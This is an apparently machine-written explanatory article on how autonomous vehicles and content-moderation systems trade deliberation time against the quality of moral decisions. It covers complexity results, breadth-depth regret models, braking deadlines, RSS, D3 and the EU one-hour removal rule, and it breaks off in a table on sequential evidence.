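# How Autonomous Systems Trade Speed Against the Quality of Moral Choices

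## Why moral judgement takes time that a machine may not have

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Most of its technical work deals with what such a machine ought to do, including whose interests count and which rules, if any, hold without exception. Time limits also make moral choices difficult. Cars, drones, systems that moderate online discussion and software agents often have seconds or less to respond, but careful moral judgement needs evidence and computation, which take time. A system can therefore do wrong by acting before it has judged the situation well, or by judging well but acting too late.

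### A van and an unclear shape

Suppose a driverless delivery van is passing a row of parked cars on a wet evening when its camera and laser scanner detect something low and dark at the kerb ahead. It may be a bin bag or a child crouching to fetch a ball. The van can carry on, slow down, brake hard or swerve, and any of these could hurt someone, such as the child, a cyclist riding close behind or a driver coming the other way.

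Several stages lie between the shape and the van's response. The sensors take measurements, and software uses these to detect objects and estimate their positions, speeds and probable identities. More software predicts what each object will do next and compares the manoeuvres open to the van. A controller then operates the brakes and steering, which also take time to act. The *latency* is the whole delay from an event in the world to the system's response. The *deadline* is the moment after which a response loses most or all of its value; for the van, it depends on speed and stopping distance. The *time budget* is the time before the deadline, which sensing, interpretation, deliberation and action must share. *Deliberation* means computation that compares possible actions by their effects on people and by the rules that apply. It comes after sensing and interpretation, so a slow sensor or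 classifier leaves less time for it.

A van that brakes hard at the first dark patch will brake for bin bags. Engineers call this a *false alarm*, a response to a danger that is not there. It can still cause harm, because a cyclist behind may hit the van. A *miss* is a failure to respond to a real danger. The van can miss by mistaking a child for a bag, or by recognising the child too late to avoid a collision. Waiting for more evidence usually lowers the risk of a false alarm, but past some point it raises the risk of a miss.

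Designers can work within these time limits by using an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the choice from deliberating longer, minus the expected loss from the delay. When it falls to zero, the system should act. Designers also choose a *fallback action* beforehand, such as slowing down in lane, for cases where the system cannot finish deliberating in time.

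Measurements keep arriving while the van's software works. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers 60 in two seconds. This *data stream* certainly adds work, because a program must interpret each image before it can serve as evidence. If interpreting one image takes longer than a thirtieth of a second, the van must either drop images or act on old ones. The stream is less certain to add knowledge. Rain on the lens blurs all 60 images in much the same way, so they repeat one mistake. If the errors in any two images have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cannot bring the variance of the error below half that of a single image, however many images the van collects. The street also changes, so an early image may be a good record of a scene that is now different. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Stenseke (2023) lists partial information, constant change and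 short decision times among the features that make real moral problems harder than textbook ones.

### Why the comparison of actions costs so much

Even textbook moral problems are hard to compute. Stenseke's paper applies computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to problems from moral philosophy. His first example is a customer at a salad bar. If the customer knows how good each ingredient tastes alone, they can walk along the bar once and take everything above some threshold, which means a thousand checks for a thousand ingredients. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may both score highly and taste disgusting together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to judge combinations. A bar with *n* ingredients allows 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients, that makes 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining them all at one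 a second would take about 34 years.

A customer who tries a billion salads a second needs 13 days to try every combination of 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke mistakenly writes 37 billion years.) Each extra ingredient doubles the work, so a machine twice as fast can handle only one more ingredient in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number of steps has to grow exponentially or faster, the problem is *intractable*.

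Stenseke then replaces ingredients with actions. He starts with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their outcomes. To simplify the machine's task, he gives it an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any course of action in a single step. Finding the best single action then takes one query per action. Scoring each action on several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, multiplies the queries by the number of values, which is still manageable if the machine can simply add up the scores. For plans of up to two actions, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of available actions. It grows far faster when plans can be of any length. Four available actions give 15 plans if order makes no difference and 64 if it does, as it would for a van that can brake and then steer or steer and then brake. Ten actions give 1,023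 unordered plans and 9,864,100 ordered ones.

No real machine has the oracle, so it must work out for itself what each action would cause, usually from probabilities. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those it depends on. Stenseke's example connects a public holiday and rain, through staffing and stress at a railway station, to a runaway trolley and the people on the track. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network of this kind is *NP-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which checking a proposed solution is quick. Nobody has found a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But the difficulty depends heavily on the network's structure. If the variables form a simple chain, the work grows only in proportion to their number.

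Noise makes the calculation harder. A machine that cannot observe the true state of the world has to keep a probability for every possible state, and it has to choose actions partly for the information they will provide, such as slowing down to get a second look at the shape. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. Planning optimally in it over a limited number of steps is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE, which researchers believe is larger than NP. Over an unlimited future the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke adds the example of a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where watching one child means that information about the others becomes outdated. A van with limited computing power has a similar problem when it must choose which of many moving objects to analyse closely, and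 in the general version of this problem even a guaranteed approximation is infeasible to compute.

Rules seem to offer a way to make moral decisions quickly, because a rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes one look-up. Deontology, the family of theories that judge an action by whether it conforms to duties, seems to provide such rules. Stenseke cites some formal support for this idea from work by Lindner and colleagues on action plans. Checking a plan against duty-based principles took time proportional to the plan's length, while checking it against a utilitarian principle was PSPACE-complete. He also cites experiments in which an extra mental task lengthened people's reaction times for typically utilitarian judgements but did not change them for other judgements.

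His reply is that the look-up is cheap only on two conditions. The machine must be able to tell that X really is X, and Y must be the right response in every case of X. For the van, "do not harm others" comes down largely to avoiding collisions. For a robot in a classroom the same words cover an open-ended set of ways to hurt a child, and nobody has written them down. The costs return as soon as the machine has to interpret or justify a rule:

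- The golden rule is cheap if the machine consults only one set of preferences. If it has to check two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people, it makes 80 billion checks, and it needs to know the preferences first.
- A machine that looks for rules everyone would have reason to keep, and that also give the largest joint benefit, has to solve a problem from game theory that is NP-hard.
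- Formal logics of obligation and permission mostly inherit the PSPACE-completeness of the logics from which they descend. One of them is undecidable. Governatori and colleagues built a tractable one by sharply limiting what it can express.

A rule is quick to apply because somebody has already done the hard part, by reasoning, learning from cases or collecting moral knowledge. The rule's quality depends on how well they did it.

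### How much the hardness results prove

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows for a machine that must find the exact best answer to every problem of these kinds, given the usual unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast exact algorithm. But the results describe worst cases and exact solutions, and a designer seldom needs either. A van with six manoeuvres and a dozen objects around it faces a small input. For many NP-hard problems, the running time grows steeply with only one part of the input, so an algorithm can handle them well as long as that part stays small. Many also have fast approximation algorithms, with a proof that the answer lies within a known distance of the best one.

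An approximation can be provably within a certain distance of the best solution and still be far from it. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation achieves 50. Somebody would have to argue that 50 is acceptable, and complexity theory cannot help with that argument. Some of the problems above are also hard to approximate, including computing probabilities in arbitrary Bayesian networks. Restricting the problem helps, but a restricted model may leave out the causal link that matters in practice. Stenseke grants that a complexity analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence offers little insight unless it starts from what that particular car can do.

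Adding one more option, one more party whose fate depends on the others, or one more step of foresight tends to multiply the work a system must do. A designer with limited computing time therefore has to choose what to leave out.

### Breadth, depth and regret

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a paper for a machine ethics workshop at the AAAI-26 conference, describes the trade-off between speed and the quality of moral choices mathematically. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that reasoning should be judged in light of the decision-maker's limited time, information and computing power.

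One model represents a moral situation as a graph. Each node is someone or something whose condition matters morally, and a link between two nodes means that the condition of one can affect that of the other. A welfare function assigns a value to the state of the graph at each moment by adding terms for the individuals and their relations. The value of an action is the sum of welfare over all future moments, with later moments discounted by a constant factor. An agent with unlimited resources would calculate this sum for every action and choose the action with the highest total.

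A real agent cuts corners in two places. It may lump individuals together, and anything it lumps together it must then treat alike. *Moral breadth*, *b*, is the number of nodes plus the number of links that the agent still represents separately. It may also stop looking ahead after *H* steps, and *H* is its *moral depth*. The price of these shortcuts is *regret*:

R = M*(best action) − M*(chosen action)

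where M* is the true value over the whole future. Regret is thus a measure of moral quality: how much worse the chosen action is than the one that an agent with unlimited time and information would choose, by the same moral standard. Zero means that the shortcuts did no damage. The word is technical and has nothing to do with feeling sorry, which is the sense it carries in virtue ethics.

Breadth and depth compete because both cost computation. Kanwal and colleagues adopt the formula

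αb + βbH^p ≤ B

where B is the computing budget. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second that of simulating it forward. The constants α and β set the price of each, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the price rises with depth. For a machine of fixed speed, B is simply the time left for deliberation multiplied by the operations it performs per second.

In the simplest case, α, β and *p* all equal 1 and the budget is 120. The condition becomes b(1 + H) ≤ 120, so the greatest depth within budget is 120/b − 1, rounded down. The last column shows the same calculation with *p* = 2, where looking further ahead uses up the budget faster.

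| Breadth b | Depth affordable, p = 1 | Depth affordable, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are worse than they look, because *b* counts links as well as individuals. Four parties who can all affect one another have six links between them, so b = 10 and the van can look eleven steps ahead. Eight such parties have 28 links, so b = 36 and the van can look only two steps ahead on the same budget. Doubling the number of people the van tracks individually would therefore remove most of its foresight.

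The paper treats the classic ethical theories as different ways of using limited time for deliberation. Act utilitarianism uses it to consider many parties. Contractualism, which asks whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, considers few parties but traces their objections a long way. Virtue ethics needs almost no deliberation at the moment of decision because it relies on dispositions the agent acquired earlier, so it is fast but sensitive to changes of context. These sketches are caricatures, as the paper acknowledges, but they suggest that two agents with identical values can disagree because one considered more parties and the other traced the effects further. An auditor who finds a moderation system at odds with a human reviewer therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the system's values are wrong.

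### A sanction that looks right for six steps

The paper's worked example is a platform moderating a network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector who passes the extremists' influence to the moderates. Six links join them, so b = 11. Each user has a level of polarisation, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates, and spreads along the links. The platform may impose sanctions once, at the start. A sanction lowers a user's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts that user's influence to a tenth. It also causes resentment, which adds to polarisation and fades by only 5 per cent a step. Welfare falls as polarisation and disagreement between linked users rise, so every value below is negative, and the option closest to zero is the best.

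| Steps considered | No sanction | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions both the extremists and the connector, because this immediately cuts off contact with the moderates through the connector. The connector is well connected, and their resentment does its damage later. A planner that looks ten steps ahead accounts for that damage and sanctions only the extremists, which is also the best of the three options over an unlimited future. The two-step planner's choice has a regret of about 0.32.

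When the example is recomputed from its published parameters, the wider sanction stays ahead for six steps, counting the moment of the sanction as the first, and falls behind at the seventh, by −0.539 to −0.531. Under the formula above with b = 11, a budget of 120 allows nine steps, and the planner gets the answer right. A slow sensor might cut the budget to 80, which allows only six steps, and the planner would then sanction the wrong person even though its values had not changed.

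Breadth affects both how many steps the planner can take and which sanctions it can choose. If the planner merges the two extremists into one group and the two moderates into another, and keeps the connector apart, it has three nodes and two links to represent. A budget of 80 then allows 15 steps, which is more than enough, and this simplification saves time without ruling out the right sanction. A slightly coarser grouping, which puts the connector in with the extremists, allows 25 steps but forces the planner to treat all three alike. It then cannot sanction the extremists alone, and the regret stays at 0.32 whatever the depth.

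Doing nothing is the worst option in the table at every depth. Its regret over the unlimited future is about 0.71, more than twice that of the hasty sanction. So a platform that kept deliberating and never acted would have done worse than one that acted after looking two steps ahead, even in an example built to show the harm of shallow reasoning.

### What the model takes for granted

Regret has to be measured against a moral standard, which Kanwal and colleagues assume is given. Dignum (2017) points out in *Responsible Autonomy* that different ethical theories give different answers to the same dilemma, and that cultures rank the same values differently. A car whose designers put benevolence first might protect the pedestrian, while one designed around its user's pleasure and comfort might protect the passenger. Each choice could have zero regret by its own standard and high regret by the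 other. Similarly, in the moderation example, someone who holds that a platform may not punish users merely for having extremist contacts would rule out the wider sanction in a single check, without any simulation. Designers can still use regret if they state the standard along with the number.

The model also assumes that the planner has an exact description of how its world works. In the example, the planner uses the correct rate at which resentment fades, 5 per cent a step, a figure that real moderators would not have. If it had used 50 per cent instead, looking further ahead would have given it little reason to spare the connector.

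Kanwal and colleagues stipulated the cost formula because it is easy to work with and respects some lower bounds. They did not fit it to any running system. It leaves out the computation needed to search among plans, which is the source of most of Stenseke's hardness results. If an agent can take any of three actions at each step, two steps of foresight give nine sequences to compare and eleven steps give 177,147, but the formula covers the simulation of only one. The moderation example avoids this problem because the platform acts once and the authors compare only three of the 32 possible sets of sanctions. For a van that can adjust its course many times, the real trade-off between breadth and depth is probably steeper than the table suggests.

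A little experimental evidence suggests that weighing more moral considerations takes more time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning algorithm that weighs several moral theories at once, and tests it on a dilemma about stealing insulin in which the interests of two people, Hal and Carla, conflict. The theories included concern for Hal alone, concern for Carla alone, an absolute ban on stealing, and a version that allows stealing with compensation. The researchers ran each combination of theories five times on a problem with just 286 pairs of state and time step. Running time tended to rise with the number of moral considerations, though absolute prohibitions were comparatively easy to process. A test of one algorithm on one small dilemma cannot establish how quickly running time grows as considerations are added.

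Two omissions, the effect of delay and noise, matter more for machines that work from live data. In *Bounded Morality* the budget is a hard limit and the world does not change while the planner uses it, so a planner gains nothing by finishing early. On a real street, a child keeps moving while a van plans. *Bounded Morality* also states that its errors come only from lumping and from stopping early, never from uncertainty about the facts. Under that assumption a deep enough planner always finds the best action its representation allows, but with noisy data it may not. If a van's forecast is right with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, then two steps are all correct 81 per cent of the time, five steps 59 per cent and eleven steps 31 per cent. Beyond some depth the van would be comparing manoeuvres by their effects in a future that is unlikely to happen, and it would do better to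 use the remaining milliseconds to look at the kerb again.

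## Working out how much time a decision allows

Kanwal and colleagues treat the computing budget as fixed. For a vehicle, a designer can calculate it from speed, distance and braking strength.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a person steps into the road 25 m ahead, and that hard braking slows the car by 7 m/s every second. Its braking distance is v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 m. The car covers the other 8.9 m in 0.6 s, so the brakes must act within that time. If sensing, interpretation and actuation take 0.35 s together, about 0.25 s is left for deliberation.

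Small changes in the inputs greatly change the time available. If rain reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop and has 0.17 s left before it must brake. Sensing and actuation alone take longer than that, so faster deliberation could not prevent the collision. On a dry road, the time for deliberation runs out at about 16.4 m/s, only 5 km/h faster than in the example. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car has 1.4 s to deliberate.

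### What a late response costs

If the brakes act t seconds after the person appears, and t is more than about 0.6, the car hits the person at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − vt))

where d is the original 25 m. The results form a *cost-of-delay curve*, which relates the harm to the time of the response.

| Brakes act after | Road left | Impact speed | Share of original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
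| 0.6 s | 16.0 m | 1.0 m/s | under 1% |
| 0.7 s | 14.5 m | 4.7 m/s | 10% |
| 0.8 s | 13.0 m | 6.6 m/s | 19% |
| 1.0 s | 10.0 m | 9.2 m/s | 38% |
| 1.2 s | 7.0 m | 11.3 m/s | 56% |
| 1.4 s | 4.0 m | 13.0 m/s | 75% |
| 1.67 s | 0 m | 15.0 m/s | 100% |

Impact speed is zero if the car responds by the deadline, and after that it rises steeply at first and then more slowly. The first tenth of a second of lateness adds 4.6 m/s and the next adds 1.9 m/s. The energy of the impact, however, rises at a constant rate, by about 9 per cent of the car's original energy for each tenth of a second, until the car reaches the person without having braked at all. Responding as quickly as possible is therefore still worthwhile after the deadline has passed.

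The flat part of the curve is also a simplification, because it includes only harm to the person ahead. If the brakes act after 0.35 s, the car can brake at 5.7 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² and still stop in time, which gives a cyclist behind it a better chance of stopping.

Each possible action has its own deadline. A swerve that moves the car 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s, in which the car travels 13.4 m. The car can therefore start to swerve as late as 0.77 s after the person appears, nearly 0.2 s after it becomes too late to stop by braking. If the planner uses those 0.2 s to compute, the car can still avoid the person, but only by entering the oncoming lane.

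### Turning response time into metres

A designer can also fix the response time first and work out how much road it requires. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did this at the driving technology company Mobileye. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a car can check. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

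d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max) ]₊

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the response time of the rear car. The terms have the following meanings:

- v_r ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds.
- ½ a ρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates during that time at the highest rate allowed, a.
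- (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, at b_min, the weakest braking it may use.
- v_f² / (2b_max) is the braking distance of the front car at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from it.
- The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

The safe gap allows for the rear car accelerating before it brakes, because the front car may brake just as the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car cannot react to something it has not yet processed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, explains that a real car could not follow a rule without a response time. Since the rule does not restrict what the rear car does during the response time, ρ, the gap has to cover the worst case, which is full acceleration.

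If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is 13.8 m for a response time of 0.25 s, 19.3 m for 0.5 s and 30.8 m for 1 s. Around half a second, each extra tenth of a second adds about 2.2 m to the gap. The car would cover 1.5 m of this at a steady speed, and the rest allows for possible acceleration and the longer braking distance it causes. For cars driving towards each other, the model adds the response and braking distances of both, so a delay in both cars increases the gap by roughly twice as much as a delay in one.

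Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which brakes as required whenever the gap is too small will never hit the car in front, provided that the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than an assumed maximum, b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the same rules, for traffic moving in the same direction and in opposite directions. The proof holds only under the stated assumptions, and someone has to choose values such as b_max. A very high b_max is a safer assumption but requires longer gaps. If it is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these values so that all drivers know what they may assume about one another.

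### What slowing down early costs others

Both calculations show that a car can gain time for deliberation by driving more slowly or keeping a larger gap. It can also start to slow before it has identified the object ahead. In the braking example, braking gently at 2 m/s² as soon as the sensors report something extends the time for deliberation from 0.25 to 0.35 s, and braking at 4 m/s² extends it to 0.62 s. If the object turns out to be a bin bag, the car has braked unnecessarily, but less hard than in an emergency stop.

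Gaining this extra time inconveniences other road users. A car that drives at 10 instead of 15 m/s adds 33 s per kilometre to the journey of everyone stuck behind it, and some of them will try to overtake. Larger gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With the RSS numbers above and cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 2,220 cars an hour if each has a response time of 0.5 s, but about 1,510 if each takes 1 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that very defensive driving confuses human drivers. The extra time mostly benefits the few people who would otherwise have been hit, while slightly inconveniencing many other travellers. A designer who picks a cruising speed is therefore trading one group's interests against the other's, perhaps without noticing.

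### Hard, soft and changing deadlines

Engineers call a deadline *hard* if a late result counts as a failure, and *soft* if a late result loses value gradually. In the braking example, avoiding the person has a hard deadline at 0.6 s, while reducing the injury has a soft one that runs until 1.67 s. The response time in RSS is hard, because the proof fails if the car takes longer than ρ even once. A designer therefore has to set ρ by the car's slowest response, not its average.

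The traditional way to guarantee a hard deadline is to reserve for each program the longest time it could take. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* attributes the growing difficulty of doing this to modern processors, whose caches and pipelines make running times vary widely, with occasional very long ones. The traffic adds to the variation. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) analysed recorded data from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found that the 99th-percentile perception time was 3.3 times the mean. Reserving enough time for the worst case would leave the computer idle most of the time, when it could have run a slower, more accurate program.

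The same researchers measured how running time depends on the scene. Programs that track moving objects took longer as the number of objects grew, and the running time of two programs that predict movements rose in proportion to how far ahead they predicted. This gives a little support to the idea that breadth and depth compete for time, though the programs dealt with how cars and pedestrians move, not with people's welfare.

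Deadlines also vary from scene to scene, and a slower program can leave a car with more time if it detects the danger sooner. Gog and colleagues put a dummy pedestrian in front of a real test car and compared two object detectors, one fast and one accurate. The accurate one recognised the pedestrian from 72 m away and the fast one only from 40 m. At 7 m/s, the car needed 7.7 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the accurate one, so only the fast one would save a pedestrian who stepped out 10 m ahead. (The paper uses a distance of 12 m, but by its own figures the car could stop within that distance with either detector.) At 17 m/s, the accurate detector does better. The car needs about 52 m to stop with it, well within its 72 m detection range, whereas with the fast detector the car needs 43.4 m but detects the pedestrian only at 40 m.

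### The D3 system

D3, short for Dynamic Deadline-Driven, is a way of organising driving software so that its deadlines change with the situation. A central program, the deadline policy, uses information such as the car's speed and the distance to obstacles to calculate how soon the whole system must respond. It then divides that time among the components for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Each component picks a method that usually finishes within its share. If a component still misses its deadline, a prepared routine immediately releases a rougher result, such as the previous plan adjusted to the car's new position, and later components receive notice that they have less time or incomplete input. After several misses, the policy can switch to a simple manoeuvre such as braking or pulling over.

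Gog and colleagues tested D3 over 50 km of difficult simulated driving. They ran the same driving software, Pylot, under four kinds of timing.

| Timing of the software | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed intervals, long enough for the worst case | 78 |
| Each component starts when its input arrives | 36 |
| Best fixed deadline | 34 |
| Deadline that changes with the situation | 25 |

The paper's main result is a 68 per cent reduction in collisions, from 78 to 25. But the best fixed deadline prevents 44 of those 53 collisions, and changing the deadline prevents another nine. With counts this small, chance could fairly easily produce a difference of nine. The stronger evidence for changing deadlines comes from two staged scenarios, which show why no fixed deadline suits both.

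In one scenario, a person steps out from behind a truck as the car approaches at 12 m/s. The car hit the person at 6.9 m/s with a deadline of 500 ms and at 4.3 m/s with 250 ms, but with 200 ms it swerved clear. With 125 ms it hit the person at 5.2 m/s, because the only detector fast enough did not recognise the person until the car was 12 m away. In the other scenario, the car approaches a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle at 10 m/s. It stopped in time with deadlines of 400 and 500 ms and crashed with all the shorter ones. D3 avoided a collision in both scenarios at these speeds. At the highest speed tested in each, it crashed, and at a higher impact speed than with at least one of the fixed deadlines.

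sysartifacts' *D3*, the record of an independent check for the conference, states that evaluators reproduced the results, using a machine that the researchers had supplied. The tests changed only the detector and left the other components alone, and the policy was a simple one that the researchers built to demonstrate the mechanism. The running times, from 20 ms for the fastest detector to 262 ms for the most accurate, depend on their hardware. On a faster computer the car could use the accurate detector in more situations, but the limit set by its brakes would stay the same.

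### A deadline set by law

Physics sets the deadline for a car once its speed and distance are fixed, but legislatures or companies choose other deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2021/784 lets the authorities of any EU country order a hosting service, such as a social network or a video site, to take down terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. The service must do so as soon as possible and at most one hour after receiving the order, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*. The rule has applied since 7 June 2022. eucrim's *Regulation addressing the dissemination of terrorist content passed* reports that the limit is one hour because the EU considers such content most harmful in the first hours after it appears.

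The hour leaves the service little time for judgement and is not meant for that purpose. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that a service may refuse to carry out an order only because of manifest errors or technical problems. If it thinks the content is lawful, it must still remove it first and object afterwards. The authority deliberates before the hour begins, and any review by the service or a court comes after removal. The risk of wrongful removal therefore depends mainly on how carefully the authority judged and whether anyone later corrects its mistakes.

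Critics doubt both. FRA interviewed 62 experts from authorities, hosting services, civil society and universities, but does not claim they are representative. Many considered the definition of terrorist content unclear, and some authorities found Arabic material hard to assess because its meaning depends so much on context and dialect. Large services said they try to check an order first but mostly have to remove the content before they get an explanation. Smaller ones tend to trust the authority, partly for fear of fines. FRA also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that judicial review only after the event may not protect people enough from abuse. In 2020 the French Constitutional Council struck down a similar one-hour duty in a national law as a disproportionate limit on free speech. *Between policy and reality*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls on the EU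 to withdraw and replace the regulation.

The European Commission has defended the rule mainly by pointing to its safeguards. When the rules began to apply, the Commission's *Security Union* described strong protections against erroneous removals and noted that every order must contain a justification. The Commission planned a full evaluation for June 2024 but postponed it, partly because countries and companies had sent key information late, as Kroet (2024) reported in *EU review of terrorist content online pushed back to include Israel-Gaza war*. The evaluation counted more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. As of April 2025, services had taken the content down in 92 per cent of cases. *المفوضية الأوروبية*, from the Emirati news agency WAM, reported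 that the Commission had concluded the rules were effective.

The 92 per cent figure measures compliance, which a wrongful removal raises as much as a justified one, so it does not refute the critics. A better indication would be how often authorities withdraw orders that somebody has checked. Head Topics' *BKA nutzt Löschersuchen als bevorzugtes Mittel gegen Terrorinhalte online*, a summary of a German news report, says that in 2025 Germany's federal police reviewed 28 foreign orders to German services, and that the issuing authorities withdrew six after objections. That is a high share, but the sample is tiny and the figures are second-hand, and an authority may withdraw an order for reasons other than having misjudged the content.

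### Whether the deadline can be moved

The one-hour clock starts when the service receives the order, however old the post is. Some civil society and academic experts told FRA that authorities do not always send orders immediately. They may collect material and then send many orders together, which leaves the service one hour for the whole batch. Some authorities told FRA that they accept delays of up to 24 hours. People in all the groups FRA interviewed agreed that footage of an attack in progress needs to come down quickly, but some questioned whether everything else the law covers is as urgent.

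Authorities already use a slower procedure far more often. They sent almost 190,000 *referrals*, compared with the 3,400 orders. A referral asks a service to check content against its own terms and leaves the decision to the service. Referrals have no legal deadline, although some experts expect a response within a day. They also lack the legal safeguards of a removal order, and a service may comply without much thought to avoid receiving an order. For comparison, Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes first transparency report on EU hate speech removal* gives a median of 3.05 hours for TikTok to act on user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025. eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda* reports that the Commission has announced a possible revision of the one-hour rule.

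Before trying to make the system decide faster, a designer should therefore ask whether the deadline can be moved. A car might be able to drive more slowly past parked vehicles, keep a larger gap or carry a longer-range sensor. For a moderation system, the designer should find out when the harm occurs and whether a temporary block would prevent most of it while a person reads the post. Each of these changes has a drawback for someone, and sometimes, as with a live stream of a shooting, no extra time is available. But if an authority has spent three days collecting old posts to send in one batch, the service could probably take another day to read them.

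## Deciding when the evidence is good enough

Each time a new measurement arrives, a system can act on the evidence it has or wait for another measurement. Another measurement may correct a mistake, but waiting for it uses up part of the time budget. In the simplest case, the system has no time left to wait, and how much evidence it needs depends only on how bad the two possible mistakes are.

### How likely the danger has to be

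Let p be the probability of danger given the evidence so far, C_false the harm of a false alarm and C_miss the harm of a miss, and suppose that a correct choice costs nothing. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds back, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

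An autonomous system can decide when to act by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, a principle that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states for classifiers in general. If braking hard for a bin bag has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a child has a loss of 99, a driverless van should brake once the probability of a child exceeds 1 per cent. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so 10 and 990 give the same threshold.

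Each action has its own threshold. Suppose needless gentle braking does a twentieth of the harm of a needless emergency stop, and gentle braking prevents half the harm of a collision. The van should then brake gently once p exceeds 0.05 / (0.05 + 49.5), or about 0.1 per cent, which is well below the threshold for braking hard.

### Where the costs come from

Treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm is a value judgement, which measurements of the street cannot settle. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) makes this point about standard programming packages, which let the user weight the two errors but cannot compute the best weights. Many packages weight them equally by default, and the paper argues that keeping this default is also a value judgement. Equal weights would give the van a threshold of 50 per cent, so it would drive on towards something that was 49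 per cent likely to be a child.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses courts that detain defendants before trial. A false positive harms a defendant who would have done nothing wrong, while a false negative puts other people at risk. Weighing their claims against each other is a moral question, and the paper adds that a decision-maker may also care about what people deserve, give priority to the worse off or want to avoid large risks. In the van's case, much of the harm from a false alarm falls on a cyclist behind it, and the harm from a miss falls on the child.

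A designer can at least show how much depends on the judgement. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard sequence of offers or leave it. It sets the cost of wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence at 1 and tries seven values, from 0.1 to 9, for the cost of wrongly taking one out. As that cost rises, the threshold for keeping a kidney in the sequence falls from 91 per cent to 10 per cent. The same kidney, with a probability of 50 per cent, stays in if the cost of wrongly taking it out is 4 and leaves if that cost is 0.25.

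*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that leave out how bad one of the two possible errors would be. The correct answer is to give a probability, name the missing information and make no decision, because the threshold for acting depends on how bad both errors are. An autonomous van cannot withhold a decision, since driving on is also a decision. If it brakes when the probability of a hazard reaches p, its threshold implies that a miss is (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, even if its designers never discussed how bad each error would be. A threshold of 10 per cent implies that a miss is nine times as bad, and an assessor can ask whether the people on the street would agree.

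### Testing while the data arrive

Suppose the van's detector fires on 90 per cent of frames if a person is there and on 30 per cent if not. A frame on which it fires is then three times likelier if there is a person. Suppose also that one in a thousand such shapes is a person, which makes the starting odds 1 to 999. Each frame on which the detector fires triples the odds:

| Frames on which the detector fires | Odds of a person | Probability |
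|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |

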